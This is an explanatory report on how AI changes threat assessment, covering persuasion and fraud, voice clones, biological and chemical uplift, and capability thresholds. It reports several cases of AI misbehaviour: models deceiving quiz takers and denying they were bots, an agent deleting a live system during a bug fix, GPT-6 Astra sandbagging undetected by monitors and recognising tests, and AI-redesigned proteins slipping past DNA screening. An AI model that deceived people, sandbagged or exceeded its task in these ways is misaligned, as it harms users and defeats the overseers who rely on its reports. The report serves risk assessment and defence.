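| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | −4.1 points |

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it delivers. It could produce more text in the available time than any human, but the experiment doesn't show that it argued better than the debaters. If anything, the debaters were slightly more persuasive per word. Multiplying words per exchange by the number of exchanges gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the slowed AI and 280 for the coached debaters, who did just as well. The full-speed AI wrote about 1,900 words, nearly seven times as many as the debaters, and its effect was about 1.4 times as large.

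Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable factual claims explains most of the difference. The full-speed AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and still matched the slowed AI. The slowed AI also used a strategy built around giving lots of information, so a model trained to write short messages might have beaten the debaters.

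The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was also barely related to how much of what they heard was false. This matters to an attacker because inventing facts is quicker than finding them.

How much the throughput advantage matters depends on the situation. At the debaters' pace, a human would need almost nine minutes to write 294 words. That is far too slow for a live chat but fine for an email, so the AI's lead over a single patient correspondent might be smaller in email. On the telephone, people speak at about 150 words a minute, so a 294-word reply would take about two minutes. An AI system that talked much faster would be hard to follow and would probably arouse suspicion. Even at a normal speaking pace, though, an AI system could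 make thousands of calls at once.

### Giving money away

People can change their opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment involved real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to an AI, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

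Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the difference of 14.7 pence is well established. The canvassers may have been less comfortable with text than with conversation in person. The experiment didn't test a slowed AI, so it isn't clear whether throughput explains this result too.

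### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interest. These experiments don't test that prediction, because someone who gives 50 pence to a children's charity may be glad to have done it.

The closest thing to a test is the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid people for correct answers while a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding.

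People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. That fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55.1% when Claude did, so Claude's deception reduced accuracy by nearly twice as much as a human's. Writing more may also have helped Claude, which wrote about 70 words to the humans' 14.

This is evidence against the prediction, but it isn't strong. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers with no training, and their targets lost very little by answering wrongly. Liu and colleagues also found that people initially followed Claude's advice about 13 points more often than the humans' advice, but this lead shrank by about 1 point with each question. People who remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one trusted it less afterwards. Losing trust at that rate would defeat a fraud that needs weeks of cooperation, but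 not one that needs a single payment.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial part, the model promoted one of two invented investment funds. People who had talked to it were more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen investments than people who had read one-sided information cards. But participants believed the stake could double, keep its value or halve, so investing wasn't obviously a bad choice, and the study had no human persuaders to compare with the model. In conversations about public policy, telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not clearly make it more persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

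Romance fraud is closer to what the prediction covers. Gressel and colleagues' interviews showed how the scam compounds divide their work, and they also ran a small trial of the trust-building stage. For a week, 22 volunteers messaged two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that made typos, paused before replying and got in touch first. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

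Those percentages correspond to about ten and four people. The human partners had six hours of training, so they were not experienced fraudsters. They also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which may have been more appealing. The volunteers' trust is better evidence. They rated the AI significantly higher on trust and sent it most of their messages, and one described spending time with it as "almost addictive".

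Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed between 2022 and 2025 said that gangs pass a victim to senior staff when it is time to take the money. The gangs evidently thought that this step still needed a skilled human. That fits the prediction, though it may only reflect the models of the time or a reluctance to risk weeks of work.

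So the prediction hasn't been properly tested, and it may never be, because no ethics board would let researchers have an AI and a professional fraudster try to steal people's savings. For a threat assessor, the more useful finding is that AI is at least competent at building trust, which is most of the work in fraud. According to the earlier cost model, targeted fraud can be profitable without expert skill.

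### Does the effect last?

Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the same issues again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

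A propagandist who wants to change how people vote next year would need to keep talking to them, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Getting their attention would also be hard, because voters would not be paid to spend 14 minutes reading political arguments, as the participants were. It matters much less to a fraudster if the persuasion fades, because the victim only needs to stay persuaded until the money is sent.

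### Can people hear that a voice is cloned?

A victim is easier to persuade if they think a relative or their boss is speaking. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from real ones. Two experiments have tested this by playing people pairs of recordings and asking whether both came from the same speaker.

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. They made the clones with a commercial program, from recordings that averaged about 12 seconds. Barrington and colleagues (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, ran a similar test. The table shows how often listeners heard one speaker:

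| Pair of recordings | Tang and Groh (all judgments) | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, both real | 69% | 100% |
| Real voice and its clone | 59% | 83% |
| Two different people | 26% | 11% |

The two sets of figures differ a lot, but the clones do about equally well in both when the results are put on a common scale. If 0 is the result for two different people and 100 is the result for two real recordings of the same person, the clones score 77 in the first experiment and 81 in the second. Some clones are much worse than others. In Tang and Groh's data, 26% of the clone pairs sounded like different speakers to most listeners.

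Sounding human is a separate question from sounding like a particular human. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that when Barrington's team asked whether a voice was AI-generated, listeners were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that AI voices, unlike some AI-generated faces, don't seem more human than real ones. A preregistered study, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), found that listeners detected AI voices significantly better than chance.

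In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard the opening lines of scam calls and correctly judged whether the voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so something was misleading them. The listeners took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human, and the AI recordings had all of these. But the test used only two AI voices and two human readers, so the result might reflect those four voices more than AI in general.

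The 2018 forecast is therefore close to correct for strangers' voices, but clones aren't yet fully indistinguishable from real speakers. Close relatives might do better than these listeners, most of whom didn't know the speakers, though a bad phone line and a frightening story would make it harder. The studies compared clones with the real speaker, so they don't show that the best clone beats the best human mimic. But no impressionist could learn a hundred voices from 12 seconds of speech each, so AI is clearly superhuman in speed and range.

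### Documented frauds

Officials have documented several cases of AI impersonation. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The US Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. Early in 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational company had paid about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call in which all the other participants were fakes. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed it was the victim. In May 2025, the FBI warned that attackers were using AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior American officials.

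None of these cases required superhuman ability. A good mimic could have recorded the Biden message, and the Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared their video in advance. AI changed who could carry out such impersonations and at what cost. Official statistics are a poor guide to how common these frauds are, because a victim who was fully deceived can't report that the voice was synthetic.

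### Defences against a convincing voice

The simplest defence is to hang up and call the person back on a known number. This works however good the clone is, because imitating a finance director's voice perfectly doesn't give the fraudster control of her phone. Companies can also require a second person to approve any large payment. Another defence is to ask something only the real person would know. In 2024 a Ferrari manager, suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up. The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word for the same reason.

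The case for these checks rests more on logic and examples like this one than on controlled trials. The checks also work only if a frightened person remembers to use them, and a skilled fraudster will have an excuse ready for why there is no time to call back. A company can reduce that risk by making the check compulsory, so that an employee doesn't have to decide whether to doubt the boss.

Using a person's voice as a password is much weaker. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025) warns that automatic speaker identification performs substantially worse on cloned voices. Tang and Groh suggest also training such systems on human judgments, so that they reject clones that a listener would notice. They would still miss clones that people also mistake for the customer. A bank is safer treating a voice like a user name, which helps to find the right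 account but doesn't unlock it.

Training people to recognize AI voices hasn't worked well so far. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make the listeners any better at telling which voices were real. Longer training might help, but the voices will probably keep improving.

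### Defences against a convincing argument

The evidence on disclosure is mixed. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), people who received a warning thought a fake video of a witness was much more likely to be fake, and less reliable. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a written message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. These results are compatible because a fake video of a witness is worthless as evidence, while an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it.

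Fraudsters won't label their messages as AI-written, so Gressel and colleagues tested whether models would admit to being AI when asked. They gave three commercial models the instructions from their romance experiment and asked questions such as "Are you a bot?" 300 times in total, and the models never admitted it. Filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta also failed to flag any of the romance-fraud conversations, because each friendly message looks harmless on its own. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more likely to disclose that they are AI, but a gang could still use an open-weight model that it has altered.

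Messaging platforms might instead limit how much text an unfamiliar account can send and how quickly. In the debating experiment, a limit like this eliminated the AI's advantage over coached champions. But the AI would still be about as persuasive as those champions, and a gang could still run thousands of accounts.

Delaying payments may be more useful. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to three extra working days while they investigate. This gives the victim time to talk to someone else, and it works whether the persuader was a human or a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the fading of persuasion over months, so their result doesn't show that three days are enough, especially if the fraudster keeps sending messages in the meantime.

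## Could AI enable biological or chemical harm beyond expert reach?

Much of a fraud or computer intrusion can be done on a computer, but a biological or chemical attack requires someone to make something physical. This is one reason researchers in this field usually separate the two effects that Sandbrink distinguished in 2023: language models lowering barriers for novices, and specialised design tools raising the maximum harm an attack could cause.

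The two effects would help different people. A novice with a chatbot would probably attempt something that experts already know how to do. A design tool is most useful to a team with its own laboratory, because someone still has to make and test its designs. Trained people are already a concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its Claude models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which summarises a Guardian article, reports five cases and notes that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. The cases are evidence that trained researchers want this kind of help, but they don't establish what the researchers meant to do with it.

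### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a working laboratory. Half could use the internet and the leading language models, with the models' safety filters off, and the other half had only the internet. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no biology teaching. They worked on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in.

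The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models may have helped with one core task, keeping cells alive. In the language model group, 68.8% succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

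Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that using a language model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it may have slightly reduced people's success or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main measure. People with language models also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it.

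A null result from this trial is not very reassuring. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also old, since participants used the best ones available between June and August 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Many people used the models poorly, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

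Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project.

A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), used the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. One core task began with a choice of materials and method that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the right materials, but only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, rather than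 the 21% that the original count implies.

Rodriguez et al. report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Better advice might have helped a lot. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

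Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet on computer-based tasks, and also outperformed experts. A new laboratory trial would show how much of that advantage remains when people do the work by hand.

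Even if AI greatly improved people's laboratory skill, risk might rise by less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently thought that obstacles other than skill would remain.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

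AI companies can't run an eight-week trial for every new model, so they rely on faster tests and set thresholds for concern. Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones:

- CB-1 applies to a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.
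- CB-2 applies to a model that can take the place of the scarce expertise that now limits the development of novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could complete a project for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

Neither threshold requires a model to exceed the human ceiling, since a model could replace a world-leading specialist by matching the specialist's ability. A narrow design tool might outperform every specialist at one step and still fall far short of CB-2 because it can't guide a whole project. An assessor therefore can't tell from these thresholds alone whether AI has raised the harm ceiling.

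Anthropic reached much the same conclusions about its leading models throughout 2026. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1. In September, Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but treated it as if it did, as it had with earlier models. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported the same two conclusions about Opus 5.5. The newest card, published in November for Mythos 5.2, also put that model below CB-2.

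The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, while experts averaged 0.22. Specialists also rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

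In another exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This is good evidence that a language model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, at least in a written plan, but five teams are too few to show how often it does.

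Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2 rests mainly on judgement. The model rarely produced new ideas, tended to return to the same design whatever the prompt, and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users carried its errors forward unless they knew the subject well enough to catch them. Similar weaknesses led reviewers to reject the AI-written research papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

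Mythos 5.2 seems to be faster but to have the same weaknesses. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the card's results from two further 16-hour exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, so the model may have made the teams about seven times as fast. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In the terms used for hacking and forecasting, this looks like superhuman speed at research and analysis, with quality still well below the best specialists'.

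### How far have outsiders confirmed this?

Outsiders have only partly confirmed the conclusions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), AISI, METR and the consultancy Frontier Design tested the model before release. Frontier Design also helped run the crop exercise, and independent specialists graded it. But METR's published findings cover AI research, not biology, and Anthropic itself decides whether the results cross a threshold.

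MCNAIR, which reviewed the published evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the decision depends heavily on evaluations by people. These are more realistic than multiple-choice tests, but the samples are small. Three chemists gave ratings of 3, 3 and 0, which doesn't establish much about chemistry. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but complains that outsiders can't tell what result would have put it above. He also doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

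Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2 during the year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" those developing novel weapons, and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August risk report, the company accepts that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but concludes that they don't meet the new definition. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

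The new wording is easier to test, since even a good search engine could "significantly help", but it also sets a higher threshold. A model that makes ten specialists twice as productive might be very dangerous without replacing any of them. A model below CB-2 may therefore still give expert teams important help, and Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise.

### What design tools have achieved

The case that AI can exceed human ability is stronger for design tools than for language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences. A specialist can reason about a few changes to a familiar protein, while a trained model can score millions of candidates and propose some that resemble nothing in nature.

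AI's best-known success in biology is predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. The developers of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, which no biologist could do as accurately by inspection. Researchers now use AI to design new proteins too, and Drug Target Review (2026) describes studies in which AI-designed molecules advanced from computer benchmarks to preclinical tests. According to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors may one day use such viruses to treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

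General-purpose models are starting to do some of this work. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 developed a method for predicting the structure of the protein shells that carry gene therapies into cells, and that it accurately modelled 28 of 34 shells. But NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that specialised tools were still better at specific tasks in the spring. A threat assessment that tested only chatbots would therefore miss part of what AI can do.

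Designing a toxic molecule does not by itself create a chemical threat. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery tool proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, a rate no team of chemists could match. But these were only candidates on a computer, and a shortage of toxic molecules was never the obstacle to most chemical attacks.

### Testing the checks on synthetic DNA

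Biological designs become physical when someone makes the DNA. Most laboratories order it from specialised companies, many of which compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI could weaken this check by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility on computers in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. heise online's *Study* reports that they used an open-source AI tool to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands went undetected. The researchers worked with the screening companies to improve the software before publishing. GlobalSpec reports that the updated systems caught 97% of the variants the team considered most dangerous.

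The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked. The study shows that AI could produce designs that the old checks missed, but not that it could produce a working weapon. It is also a good example of defenders finding and fixing a flaw first, much as software makers do.

The repair works because the software can still recognise that a protein is related to something known. Predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous is a significant future challenge, according to one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre. Screening is therefore likely to be better at keeping known harms away from novices than at stopping a capable team with an entirely new design. It also protects only where companies use it. The United States recently imposed rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts gave "tempered praise", according to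 Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

### How much does physical work limit the gain?

Sceptics make four main arguments that better AI would add little without better hands, equipment and materials.

**Tacit skill.** Much laboratory knowledge is hard to write down, just as a recipe can't teach someone how dough should feel. Hong and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of this than it first seemed, because the reanalysis showed that much of the failure came from bad advice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Novices in the trial learned one of those skills fairly often, with or without AI, but most never completed the whole sequence, and real projects have more steps.

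An attacker might also avoid the need for skill by paying others to do parts of the work, or by using an automated laboratory that carries out written instructions. But this would create another obstacle, because a company that does experiments for customers can ask who they are and why they want the work, and its trained staff may recognise a suspicious request.

**Slow experiments.** The time a project takes is roughly the number of experimental rounds multiplied by the length of each. Suppose a vaccine team expects to need 20 rounds of 30 days each, or 600 days in total. Halving the length of each round through automation would cut this to 300 days. Reducing the number of rounds from 20 to 5 through better prediction would cut it to 150 days, and doing both would cut it to 75. Slow experiments therefore don't set a fixed limit on how much time AI can save, but the saving depends on how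 well a model can predict results without doing the experiment.

There is some evidence that AI can choose experiments well. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient over several rounds, while scientists only carried out its instructions and returned the data. The figure compares the new procedure with an ordinary baseline, not with the best that specialists could have achieved by focusing on the same problem. The procedure is also routine and its result is easy to measure. A project with many unfamiliar steps and ambiguous failures would be harder.

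**Materials and equipment.** Digi24 quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London as saying that AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. Specialised equipment and controlled materials also remain hard to get. That difficulty is probably the sceptics' most durable argument about lone attackers, though it is probably the least relevant of their arguments when the threat is a government.

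Biological properties often conflict. For example, an enzyme engineered to survive a hot wash may clean less well in a cold one. If a design has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of five requirements, it has about a 3% chance of meeting them all. When the requirements conflict, the chance is lower still. Design tools can search for the rare designs that meet every requirement, and because natural proteins did not evolve for human purposes, there may be considerable room for improvement. But a tool can find these designs only if it can predict every property that matters, and data on some of those properties are scarce.

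Together, these arguments give good reasons to expect slower change here than in hacking, but they don't show that AI's abilities will stop near the human level. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials or made a dangerous biological agent on its own.

### Attack and defence at different speeds

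Attackers get results much more slowly in biology than in software, which gives authorities more time to notice their preparations. But defence after an attack is also slow, because nobody can distribute a treatment to millions of people as easily as a software patch.

Covid-19 vaccines show how slow the steps after design can be. In January 2020 scientists designed one of the vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators in Britain and the United States did not authorise the first vaccines until December. Trials, manufacture and delivery took nearly all of that time. By Amdahl's law, an AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days. AI could save more time by helping to choose a vaccine that works first time or by improving the factories, but people would still need to receive the doses.

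Defenders therefore gain more from stopping an attack early than they do in software. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme can get both, so governments mostly have to deter it.

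Layers of protection help most if they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each stop 80% of attempts, only 0.8% get past all three, but up to 20% might if the same false identity defeats every check. Restrictions on AI models are one layer. For example, Anthropic's public Fable models block most biology research requests, and vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos versions. These restrictions don't stop someone who downloads an open model and removes its safeguards, so the checks on DNA and equipment shouldn't depend on them.

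Some defences also work even if nobody knows the threat in advance. Good ventilation and well-fitting masks reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, whether natural or designed, and a hospital can install ventilation and stock masks before an outbreak. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines as well as prevent misuse.

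## How should an assessor judge capabilities that no expert has?

Most methods of threat assessment assume a human attacker. This makes them less general than a defense such as good ventilation, which protects a hospital no matter who or what designed the disease.

In 2014 the security company FireEye profiled a hacking group it called APT28. The group had compiled about 96% of its malware between Monday and Friday, and about 89% between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in Moscow's time zone. FireEye took this as evidence that the hackers worked regular hours in Russia. An AI agent can work any hours its user chooses, so compile times would be weak evidence about a group that used one.

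### Human limits in profiles and tests

A typical threat profile covers who would want to carry out an attack, how many skilled people they have and how fast those people work. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) tried to profile AI systems operating outside human control. They used the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. They believe they were the first to formally apply such a framework to a non-human attacker.

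The specialists Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought two signs of an AI attacker were especially useful. An AI agent may do far more than its task requires, or it may apply the skill of a government agency to a trivial goal. Human attackers rarely do either, because skilled labour is expensive. Analysts often infer a rich sponsor from a sophisticated attack, so if an AI agent attacked a village hotel this way, they might waste weeks looking for a government behind it. The profile is a first attempt, and Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed case to check it against.

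Assessors can also miss risks by starting with motive. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Nobody wanted the outage, so an assessor who began by listing people with a grievance would have missed this risk.

Human ability also limits what tests can measure. METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs, so a task that no person can do has no length on its scale. A test with an answer key, such as FrontierMath, covers only questions that somebody has already answered. Specialists rated Mythos 5.1's biology advice on a scale that stops at insight comparable to a world-leading expert's, so even the top rating can't show that a model has exceeded that level.

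### When the tests run out

Once an AI reaches the top score on a test, the test can't show how capable it is, just as an optician's chart can't show how good someone's eyesight is once they can read the bottom line. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that agents built by the security company Armadin beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin has a commercial interest in this claim, but Stanford University's 2026 AI Index also found that AI was reaching top scores within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years.

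Experts can write harder questions, but if a model surpasses them, they may not know what it has missed. A method from ecology helps a little. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, researchers mark the fish in one catch, release them and count the marked ones in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method to count flaws. If a human team finds *a* flaws, an AI system finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

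*N* = *ab* / *m*.

If the humans find 20 flaws, the AI finds 50, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two lists contain 60 different flaws, so about 40 remain. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If people and AI tend to find the same easy flaws, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low, so the assessor will underestimate what a better system could still find.

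Test results also depend on elicitation, meaning how hard testers try to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, calls for tests at the model's highest settings, with the best supporting software and refusals almost eliminated. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, testers should also try retraining it, since attackers could do the same. Even then, OpenAI regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

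A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could do badly on purpose without the monitors detecting it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both findings make a low score less reassuring, though neither shows that a model has hidden an ability unprompted.

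Even a failure that isn't deliberate is only limited evidence that a model lacks a capability. Infobae reports that the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's tests remained unsolved. If a model had one attempt at each of 15 equally hard challenges and failed them all, its true success rate could still be as high as 18%, because a model with that rate would fail all 15 about 5% of the time.

### Where do the thresholds lie?

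AI companies set capability thresholds to decide in advance which results call for stronger protection. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". These thresholds roughly match the distinction between lowering barriers and raising the harm ceiling, although High also covers experts who use AI to attack on a much larger scale.

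Google DeepMind has a similar set of rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version came out in September 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is instead a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but they define the risk tiers themselves.

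| Threshold | What it requires | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | People with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people | Mostly an outcome |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and use of important flaws | An outcome |
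| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal | An outcome |
| OpenAI High, AI research | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Human workers, in 2024 |
| OpenAI Critical, AI research | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Human experts, or an outcome |
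| Google DeepMind, cyber | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | An outcome |
| Google DeepMind, automated AI research | Doing the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Human teams |
| EU Code, all four risks | Measurable tiers that each company defines | Left to the company |

Thresholds that compare AI with people need a fixed baseline. If an assessor compared each new model with the tools already available, including last year's model, every step might look small even if the total change was large. OpenAI avoids this for biology by using 2021 as its baseline, but testing against that baseline gets harder each year because it's harder to find novices who have never used a good language model.

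With outcome thresholds, assessors don't have to decide who the best human is. A model that can break into many hardened systems is dangerous whether or not a human team could do the same. But assessors can't test for the worst outcomes by causing them, so they have to use substitutes, such as written plans that experts grade. Human judgement therefore still limits what they can detect.

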